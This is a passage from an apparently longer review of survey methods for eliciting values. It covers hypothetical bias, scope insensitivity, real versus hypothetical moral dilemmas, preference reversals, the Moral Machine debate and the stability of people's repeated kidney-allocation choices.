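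People sometimes understate how much they value something. Loomis and two colleagues found that hunters understated the value of deer and elk licences by about half, possibly because they feared a high answer would raise the fee.

### What the remedies achieve

One remedy, which economists call cheap talk, is to tell respondents that people in earlier surveys said they would pay more than they did, and ask them to answer as if they had to pay with their own money. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found across 67 studies that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20% on average. A cut of that size would reduce the median ratio for comparisons without a remedy from 1.58 to about 1.26. Cheap talk works better where the actual bias is larger, which may explain why some studies found no effect. Of eight estimates that Loomis tabulated,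 it eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, had no effect in one and overcorrected in one.

Researchers can also ask people how certain they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and count an uncertain yes as a no. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that this works better than cheap talk, and sometimes removes the bias or overcorrects it. The result depends on the cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 people say they would pay £20, 35 of them with a certainty of at least 7 and 20 with at least 9. The estimated share who would pay is 35% with a cut-off of 7 and 20% with a cut-off of 9, and only a comparison with real payments can show which is closer. A cut-off of about 7 has matched real donations fairly well, but donations may themselves be too low. The method is also one-sided, because it turns an uncertain yes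 into a no but leaves an uncertain no unchanged.

Surveys come closest to real behaviour when respondents think their answers matter. Loomis describes a survey about a proposed property tax for open space and historic preservation in a Massachusetts community. In the survey, 50.7% said they would vote yes, and in the real vote 53.5% did. Oddly, among respondents who believed the survey would have consequences, 57.4% said they would vote yes, which is slightly further from the result. Both figures are still good forecasts of a vote on an unfamiliar proposal.

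In laboratory experiments, hypothetical answers have also come closer to real payments when respondents swore an oath to tell the truth or were asked what other people would pay. Asking about other people removes the wish to look generous, but it measures respondents' guesses about others' values instead of their own. To choose questions for a large survey, researchers can test many hypothetical ones alongside paid games and keep those that best predict what people do in the games.

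### The same price for more birds

Even a sum that people would really pay may not measure how much they value the thing they were asked about. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked what people would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. Economists use the term "insensitivity to scope" when answers barely change with the amount of good on offer.

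Kahneman and Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. If so, $80 is roughly what people would pay to feel they had done something for birds, and the number of birds hardly matters. Diamond and Hausman went further in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), arguing that most answers don't express an economic preference at all and that governments should not use them to set damages or judge policies. Real payments wouldn't necessarily meet this objection, because people can spend real money on a good feeling too.

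Defenders of contingent valuation replied that the bird study was a poor test. Its interviewers stopped shoppers in malls, and its questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population ("much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%"). Someone who cared about the population's survival could reasonably have seen little difference between them. Carson, a leading defender, reviewed other studies in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered more money for a larger benefit. Both sides had worked on the dispute over damages from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon had funded research by the critics, and Carson had led a valuation study for the State of Alaska.

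Some insensitivity is also compatible with ordinary preferences. A person who has already paid to protect one lake has less money left and may feel less need to protect a second, so two lakes can be worth less than twice as much as one. But this can't easily explain why a hundred times as many birds would be worth only 10% more. A statistically significant increase doesn't settle the matter either, because a rise from $80 to $88 would pass that test in a large enough sample. The answers to the bird survey are decent evidence that people care about birds, but dividing the amounts by the number of birds doesn't give a meaningful price per bird.

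### Harming and sparing for real

Answers to moral questions are harder to check than answers about prices, because researchers can't stage dilemmas such as a runaway train about to kill people. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) used electric shocks instead. Each of 20 participants received £20 to spend over 20 rounds. In each round, they could pay up to £1 to weaken a shock to a person they had met, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, they could multiply whatever money they had left by up to ten. They watched the person's hand react on a screen, but the person was an accomplice and the video was pre-recorded. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

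When the shocks seemed real, participants kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Those who only imagined the situation kept £1.53. In a separate group of 88 people, 74% predicted that others would cause less harm when the situation was real.

The difference in format may explain part of this gap. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money, and the reported average and spread match two people keeping everything and the other 24 giving it all up. Participants in the real version could compromise in each round. Someone who paid 50p every time would keep £10 and still reduce every shock.

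FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed hypothetical versions, and people kept more money as the detail increased. In the most realistic one, 15 participants met the other person, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as those who believed everything was real. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people misjudged their behaviour mainly because a short description gave them too little information, rather than because no money was at stake.

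Bostyn (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway train so that it kills one bystander instead of several. Students at Ghent University saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told them that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, though no mice were actually shocked. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of 83 students who only read about the choice said they would.

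The students had also judged ten standard dilemmas. Those who more often approved of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical version, with odds 2.14 times as high for each point on a five-point scale. The figure was 1.35 in the real version, which was not statistically significant, and Bostyn concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. But the two estimates are too imprecise to show a difference between them. Students also had doubts about the real version, saying on average that they had been 55% sure no shock would come.

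Colman, Gold and Pulford object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that most research on these dilemmas asks what is morally acceptable, whereas the mouse study asked what people would do. A person may think it right to press the button but not dare to. They also point to their own earlier experiment, which produced the opposite result. Its participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five others.

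| Harm, and who decided | Moved it to the one, real version | Said they would, hypothetical version |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, students in Ghent | 84% | 66% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 80% | 91% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 49% | 73% |

These hypothetical answers were too low in one experiment and too high in the other, so no single correction could turn them all into forecasts.

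A later study from Ghent used people instead of mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Coenye, Taquet and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 438 participants could let two people receive real shocks, which were painful but did only minor harm, or shock a third person instead. Their answers to standard dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, which counts against the stronger conclusion from the mouse study. When participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share the harm out fairly, a concern that a single choice would not have revealed.

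### When real choices mislead

In all these comparisons, the real choice serves as the standard, but sometimes it is the worse evidence. Economists usually use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate what people would give up for a longer life. Suppose workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for £500. Dividing £500 by the risk gives a value of £5 million per life. If the workers wrongly believe the risk is 1 in 20,000, the same choice implies they value a life at £10 million. Dangerous jobs also differ from safe ones in other ways, and the people who take them may care less about risk than most people do.

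Chandra (2025) registered a study, *Living Large or Long*, that avoids these problems by asking people to choose between whole lives. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. Respondents read two stories of three to five paragraphs, each about a fictional person's work, family, interests and death, and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers varied the age at death at random between 60 and 90, and household income by up to a third above or below what was normal for the person's occupation. Because both varied independently of the rest of the story, the researchers could estimate how much income people would trade for a longer life without asking anyone to judge a small probability.

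The analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. People tended to choose lives with more income, more years and less hardship at work. Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time, and a person who saw it again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time, so the answers were not random. But respondents may choose the life that makes the better story. Economists also can't check these answers against real choices, as they do for mugs and donations, because no one can offer people these lives.

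Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, put a similar trade-off to 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries. Both the median and the mean answer implied that people would spend at most about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. A government could use this figure to weigh the lives a policy saves against the poverty it causes, as in a pandemic. The figure would be hard to get from observed behaviour. Respondents who have never been poor may misjudge what those two years would be like, much as readers of a short description misjudged what they would do with £20.

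Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the life stories to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Its choices matched a given respondent's about 66% of the time, more often than another respondent's choices did. This doesn't show that it knew individuals well, because it answered more consistently than people do and usually sided with the majority, and telling it about a respondent's age, family and attitudes made no meaningful difference. When it answered directly, it gave longevity about 1.4 times as much weight relative to income as people did, and when it reasoned first, about 2.3 times as much. Only the second difference exceeded the margin of error.

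## One moral question asked in several ways

People's preferences, like GPT-5.4's, can change with how they are measured, even when the options stay the same. An early demonstration used bets, whose average value researchers can calculate. A large study of self-driving cars later raised the same problem for moral questions.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average payout over many plays). One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, and the other had a smaller chance of winning a large one.

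| Safer bet | Expected value | Riskier bet | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to win $4, 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 | 33% to win $16, 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |
| 95% to win $3, 5% to lose $2 | $2.75 | 50% to win $6.50, 50% to lose $1 | $2.75 |
| 80% to win $4, 20% to lose $0.50 | $3.10 | 10% to win $40, 90% to lose $1 | $3.10 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play each one. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

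Two further experiments changed the procedure. In one, students stated the highest price they would pay to play a bet. The other used real money and the mechanism from the mug example, adapted for sellers.

| Students | Price requested | Money | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
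| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which students chose that bet. Buying prices reduced the effect, but in all three experiments students were much more likely to reverse after choosing the safer bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use the same information differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. A $4 prize with a 99% chance needs almost no adjustment. A $16 prize with a 33% chance needs to come down by about $12, and people tend to adjust too little. In the first experiment, participants priced the riskier bets $3.56 above expected value on average, and the safer ones 7 cents below. A choice between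 two bets has no such starting point, so people can compare odds with odds and losses with losses.

The experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, compared with 34% when the riskier bet had the smaller loss. The losses had no such effect on prices. Students priced the riskier bet higher more often when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03).

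In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain away the effect. They listed 13 possible explanations, including that students had too little reason to think carefully and that they distrusted psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving their subjects. They paid some students according to their answers and others a flat fee. Reversals were at least as common among the students whose pay depended on their answers.

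Preference reversals can lose people money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who preferred the safer of two bets three times out of three, but ended up pricing it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points and have no bet, and the trader could start again. The researchers explained this trap, called a money pump, to students who resisted correcting their reversals. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

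### Preferences formed while answering, or reported with error

On one account, many people have no settled value for a bet until someone asks. They form a "constructed preference" while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. Choosing between bets draws attention to the odds and losses, while pricing them draws attention to the prize, so each task produces its own preference. The rival account, which the random utility model assumes, is that people have a stable preference but sometimes report it wrongly.

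Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of the rival account. In this version, students truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, choose the wrong bet with probability r, and put the two prices in the wrong order with probability s. A reversal then occurs when exactly one of the two answers is wrong.

Chose safer, priced riskier higher = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

Chose riskier, priced safer higher = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

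If p is one half, the two expressions are equal, so both kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all cases. No other value of p makes the model fit, because the four combinations of choice and price in that experiment imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, and it can never exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

This rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but a defender of stable preferences can reply that people tend to price bets with large prizes too high. That would fit the data, and both accounts would then predict that prices favour large prizes. The accounts still have different implications for research. If a true preference exists, it makes sense to look for the procedure that distorts it least. If people form the preference while answering, researchers have to decide which conditions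 are good for forming it. The interviews don't settle which account is right, because some students treated their reversals as mistakes and others stood by both answers.

The experimenters also chose bets of nearly equal value for each pair, so the results don't show that a change of task would reverse a preference between a good bet and a terrible one. Still, the students were not indifferent. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safer bet at 3.10 when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they did not.

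### How the Moral Machine works

Moral questions have no expected values to check responses against, so it is harder to tell whether the procedure has changed the answers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions about self-driving cars through a website open to anyone. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. This is a forced choice, a question that offers only the options being compared, with no "neither" or "treat them equally".

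Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and two focused on each of six features of the potential victims: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. All the dilemmas also varied along three other dimensions, for nine in total: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. With up to five characters on each side, drawn from 20 types such as a doctor, a homeless person and a cat, about 26 million dilemmas were possible.

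The researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature matters from choices between options that differ in several features at once. The website varied the features at random, so younger and older groups had the same mix of other features on average, once the analysis adjusted for a few restrictions on the pairings. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of age by subtracting the share of older groups that users spared from the share of younger groups they spared. The difference was 0.49, on a scale where 0 would mean that age made no difference and 1 that users always spared the younger group. Since one group survived in each dilemma, users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

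Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine weights. The largest were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). The weight for sparing women over men was only 0.12, which means users spared the women about 56% of the time.

The weights also depend on which dilemmas the researchers include. The website's age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. If half of them had instead set young against young or old against old, users would have spared half the groups in those dilemmas whatever they chose. The overall share of young groups spared would have fallen from 74.5% to about 62%, and the weight for age from 0.49 to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues expect that adding such dilemmas would halve the weights for age, gender, fitness, status and species but leave the weight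 for number unchanged. The near tie between saving more lives and saving young ones is therefore partly a result of the researchers' choice of dilemmas.

Visitors to the website chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers. The weights also varied between countries. But none of the nine preferences reversed when the 492,921 users who completed a survey about themselves were split by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion.

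The results conflict with official policy in Germany. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed banning any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, and a 2021 law rules out weighing lives by personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash if a car with no special rule for children ever sacrificed a child.

### Adding a third option

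Bigman and Gray (*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, 2020) suspected that forced choices had created much of people's apparent wish to treat others unequally. They recruited 2,352 people in samples designed to resemble the populations of the United States and Britain, and asked about one feature at a time, such as gender. A randomly chosen half had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally.

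Of the people who had to choose between saving women and men, 87.7% saved the women. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Similarly, 96.1% favoured children over elderly people in the forced version, but with the third option 22.2% favoured children and 77.3% wanted equal treatment. The number of lives was the exception, because 60.0% still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment.

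In another of their studies, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features. This is weaker evidence about any single feature, because the second car took age, gender and status into account together. Someone who wanted to save children but objected to saving the rich first would have had to reject it.

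Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

### The reply and the sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They accepted that the Moral Machine gave users no way to ask for equal treatment, but objected to the wording of the new option. The other two answers stated whom the car would "kill", while this one did not mention killing. It could just as accurately have stated that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

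Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a study of 843 Americans, they changed the third option to deciding whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, equality answers were 16 to 27 percentage points less common than in the earlier study. For age they fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, and for gender only from 97.9% to 92.6%. The new wording probably contributed to the fall but may not explain all of it, because the two studies also recruited people differently and only the earlier one included Britain.

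Awad and colleagues also argue that the Moral Machine's forced choices did not require anyone to use age or gender. The options in each dilemma differed in at least two ways, so a user who thought age irrelevant could decide on something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the weight for age would have been close to zero. The results for gender support this point. In Bigman and Gray's forced version, where gender was the only difference, 87.7% saved the women, compared with about 56% in the Moral Machine.

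But users do not seem to have ignored age and gender as often as Bigman and Gray's respondents said cars should. If 22.2% of users had always saved the young, 0.5% had always saved the old and the rest had ignored age, the weight for age would have been about 0.22. The actual weight was more than twice that. For gender, the same calculation gives at most 0.02, but the actual weight was 0.12. Either the website's visitors held different views from those respondents, or some people who would choose equal treatment if it were an option still let age or gender influence a hard decision.

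The reply also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each dimension. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. The 585,531 users who moved at least one slider confirmed the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who cross legally. The most common setting was equality for fitness, gender, passengers against pedestrians and swerving, where the weights had been small. Slider settings clearly differed from choices only on social status. Users' choices had favoured people of high status, but on the slider they mostly favoured neither side.

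Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed a bias against people of low status, which users would not want a car to act on. The wish to make a good impression could also explain why the slider answers differed from the choices in the dilemmas, since dragging a slider towards executives is more embarrassing than saving an executive in a complicated accident.

The sliders are not an independent check, because the website set their starting positions from each user's answers. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that users may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, but with nine to adjust, this is little evidence about any particular dimension. At least one of the nine was moved by only 190,862 people, about a third of the total. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that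 users had moved, so it is less likely to come from users leaving sliders where they were. Even the sliders that were moved, though, had started from positions based on users' earlier choices.

### What the three instruments agree on

The table compares the Moral Machine's weights with the most common slider setting and with the most common answer when Bigman and Gray offered a third option. Where the table gives two percentages, the second comes from the study with the changed wording.

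| Dimension | Moral Machine weight | Sliders | Third option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Humans | Not asked |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | More lives | More lives (60.0%, 81.6%) |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Young | Equal (77.3%, 61.1%) |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | Legal | Equal at first, then legal (53.1%) |
| High over low status | 0.35 | Equal | Equal (84.7% after rewording) |
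| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | Equal | Equal (88.8% after rewording) |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Equal | Equal (97.9%, 92.6%) |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | Equal | Equal |
| Staying over swerving | 0.06 | Equal | Equal |

Saving more lives is the only preference that prevails under all three instruments. Sparing humans over pets prevails under both instruments that included it. The results also roughly agree on the four lowest-ranked dimensions, because a small weight in the Moral Machine and a majority for equal treatment both suggest that a feature should matter little.

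The preference for high-status people disappeared when users could reject it directly. The preference for people who cross legally depends on the wording of the question. The preference for the young is still disputed, but its direction is stable. Among Bigman and Gray's respondents who did not want equal treatment, those who favoured children outnumbered those who favoured the elderly by more than 40 to 1. A developer could be fairly sure that the public does not want cars to put the old first, but much less sure that it wants them to put the young first.

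### What "treat equally" means

Even when most people choose equal treatment, their answer leaves open what a car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people who choose equal treatment mainly want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal features should not influence the decision. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, it can ignore gender and still need a rule for choosing between them. It might stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between men and women from one accident to the next. All three rules are impartial, but only random choice gives both people an equal chance of being spared in a particular accident.

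The rules also differ when the numbers are unequal. If a car must hit either one person or three, picking at random kills the three half the time. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% of respondents chose equal treatment for larger and smaller groups, though only 0.3% wanted to save fewer people. Many of those who chose equal treatment probably did not mean that the car should pick at random.

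Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman replaced "treat equally" with three specific rules to find out which ones people would accept. Each of 102 participants answered nine questions, which tested each rule on a choice between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Participants picked the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Some may have liked staying on course because the car then doesn't swerve into anyone, rather than because it is impartial.

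The type of victim mattered more than the rule. Participants chose an impartial rule in 90% of the gender questions and 74% of the status questions, but in only 41% of the age questions, where they saved the child in the other 59%. Treating young and old equally had previously won majorities of 77.3% with Bigman and Gray's original wording and 61.1% with the revised one. The sample was small and the studies recruited different people, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

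One rule is not enough for some accidents. Suppose a car is heading for a mother and her child, and can swerve left and kill only the child or right and kill only the mother. Staying on course would be impartial, but it would kill both. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest first ruling out staying on course, because it would kill one more person, and then choosing at random between left and right. A respondent who agrees with them and one who wants the car never to swerve could both tick "treat equally".

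## The same people asked the same question again

Someone who ticks "treat equally" on Monday may not tick it on Thursday. Researchers look for such changes with test-retest studies, in which they ask the same people the same question at least twice and count how often the answers differ. Because the question stays the same, a change of task can't explain a different answer.

### What a changed answer can mean

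Suppose Emil says in March that a hospital should give its only spare kidney to the younger of two patients, and in April that the older one should have it. He may have clicked the wrong button, which is an error. He may have no view and have answered only because someone asked, which makes both answers non-attitudes. He may have formed each answer from whatever came to mind, such as a visit to his grandfather in April, constructing two different preferences. Or he may have changed his mind.

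A third interview can help show why Emil's answer changed. If he changed his mind, he should repeat his April answer in May. If April was a slip, he will probably go back to his March answer, and if he has no view, he could give either. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two interviews aren't enough to tell lasting change from random fluctuation. They add that studies with three and five interviews suggest almost all the instability in political answers is random.

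In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) set out three conditions for a clean test. Nothing relevant may happen between the two questions, respondents must not remember the first one, and those who drop out must be as stable as those who stay. A long gap helps people forget but leaves more time for events and dropouts. Jenke and King therefore ask both questions in one survey, with several similar questions in between. In earlier surveys that used this design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice.

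### Political opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse compared interviews with the same American voters from 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides on policy questions, but the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out, and answers four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers two years apart. In 1964 he concluded that large parts of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

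If people had gradually changed their minds, a correlation of 0.4 over two years should have fallen to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four. Converse instead proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest guess. Suppose 40 people in 100 have an opinion, the other 60 toss a coin, and the answers split evenly between the two sides. Between any two interviews, 30 of the guessers switch and the other 30 happen to guess the same way twice. Adding the 40 who have an opinion makes 70 people who repeat their answer, which gives a correlation of 0.4 however long the gap.

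Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, modelled how people with a steady opinion can still give different answers when questions and answer categories are vague. Achen applied the model to the main earlier study and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. For example, someone asked whether government should leave housing to private business might think of luxury flats in one interview and shelters for the homeless in the next.

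The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose all 100 people have a fixed opinion but report the wrong one 18.4% of the time. Two answers then match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.816² + 0.184² = 70% of the time, as in the example with 60 guessers. A third interview doesn't help, because in both cases about 55 people give the same answer all three times. The predictions differ much only after many interviews. After ten, about 40 people would never have switched if Converse were right, but only about 13 if everyone made errors at the same rate.

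Jenke and King reject both explanations. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question twice, compared with the 50% that coin-tossing would produce. Correcting known faults in four questions from a long-running election survey did not significantly change how often people switched answers. Asking the same other question just before it each time, so that people would have similar things in mind, did not reduce switching either. Jenke and King conclude that people have real preferences but answer with some randomness that better questions would not remove.

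Four questions are too few to rule out question wording as a problem in general, but the result does count against Achen. The case against Converse is weaker. Jenke and King point to decades of replicated findings about public opinion, but these could appear even if only 40% of respondents had opinions, because the guesses of the rest would largely cancel out. Most of their surveys also asked people to compare options that differed in several features. Some of those options were probably so close in appeal that even a person with real preferences might choose differently the second time.

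### Choosing who gets a kidney

Moral questions had received less of this testing before *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs came back in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and which patient was on the left to make the repeats harder to recognise.

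When a person chooses between the same two patients several times, their response stability is the share of those choices that went to the patient they picked more often. If Emil picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten, his stability for that pair is 80% and his instability is 20%. Stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who decided by coin toss in all ten sessions would score about 62% on average, because one patient would usually be picked more often by chance.

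In one pair from the second study, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had waited five years, had two elderly dependents and would be able to work 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited seven years, had one dependent and would be able to work 30 hours. Patient A was of normal weight and patient B was overweight. Participants chose A 63.2% of the time, and their average stability was 85.8%.

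In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with more features, including alcohol use, violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. They also repeated six pairs twice per session.

| | Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 30 | 82 | 1,410 |
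| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Average instability | About 1% in clear cases, 10% in the most divided | Up to 1% in clear cases, 12–14% in divided ones | 6–20%, higher in harder cases |

The earlier paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% for controversial cases, but the highest average in its tables is 14%. All three samples lost many participants. Keswani and colleagues analysed only people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, less than a third of those who started. If less careful people were more likely to leave, the true instability is higher than measured.

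These percentages measure something different from Jenke and King's 23%, which makes them look lower. Emil's instability is only 20%, but his ten answers form 45 possible pairs, and the two answers differ in 16 of them (36%). The averages and spreads for the divided cases in the second study, converted in the same way, imply that two answers from the same person would differ roughly a fifth of the time, so people seem to change their answers about as often on kidneys as on politics.

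With up to 20 repetitions per person, the second study can also test Converse's division between people with opinions and people who guess. If that division applied here, nearly everyone would either never switch or split their choices almost evenly. Of the 55 people counted for the pair described above (three more than in the main analysis), 20 never switched, another 20 chose the same patient at least 80% of the time, and 15 were less stable. The middle group is far too large to be the result of pure guessing, and most people in it seem to have leaned one way without being sure.

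### Why people waver

People's answers were least stable when they found the choice close. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score both patients. In the divided cases, answers were more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Some of this correlation comes from the method, because the estimates included the repeated pairs, and wavering over a pair pulls its estimated gap towards zero. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and they still found less stability in close cases.

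The random utility model predicts this pattern, so people can waver over a close call and still have stable values. Some may even be indifferent and deliberately pick either patient. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, so a system that advises hospitals should still detect when its users have no real preference.

Carelessness explains the results less well, because people in the second study took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (in one case, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). The number of differences between patients did not explain much either. In one clear case, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the divided cases, but stability was still 99.0%.

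### Whether people change how they decide

Repeated pairs show whether an answer changes, but not whether the person has started to weigh the features differently. To test this, researchers fit a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compare the models' predictions for a large set of new pairs. The degree of agreement is called model stability, and Keswani and colleagues correct it for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, it is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

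In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, which did not make this correction, models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers are not enough to determine a person's rule exactly. The researchers therefore simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and models of these simulated people agreed on 88.6% of pairs. The nine-point gap suggests that real participants changed how they decided, although their rules may just have been harder to learn than the simulated one.

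Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person did. This small gap understates how much more participants agreed with their own past selves than with strangers. The researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but fitted the models of the same person to one session each. The single-session models were noisier because they had less data, and this lowered their agreement.

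Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Random errors alone would not produce a decline over time, so a few participants may have changed their approach. Those with the most stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need people's reasons, which interviews about kidney allocation can provide.

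### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures and trained AI models to predict their choices. When they trained a separate small neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for every group.

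Part of this difference is unavoidable. If Emil chooses patient A 80% of the time, even a perfect model of his views will mispredict about 20% of his answers to that pair, so a higher error rate doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong values. It is more worrying that, for the people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. This suggests that a model trained once may become out of date.

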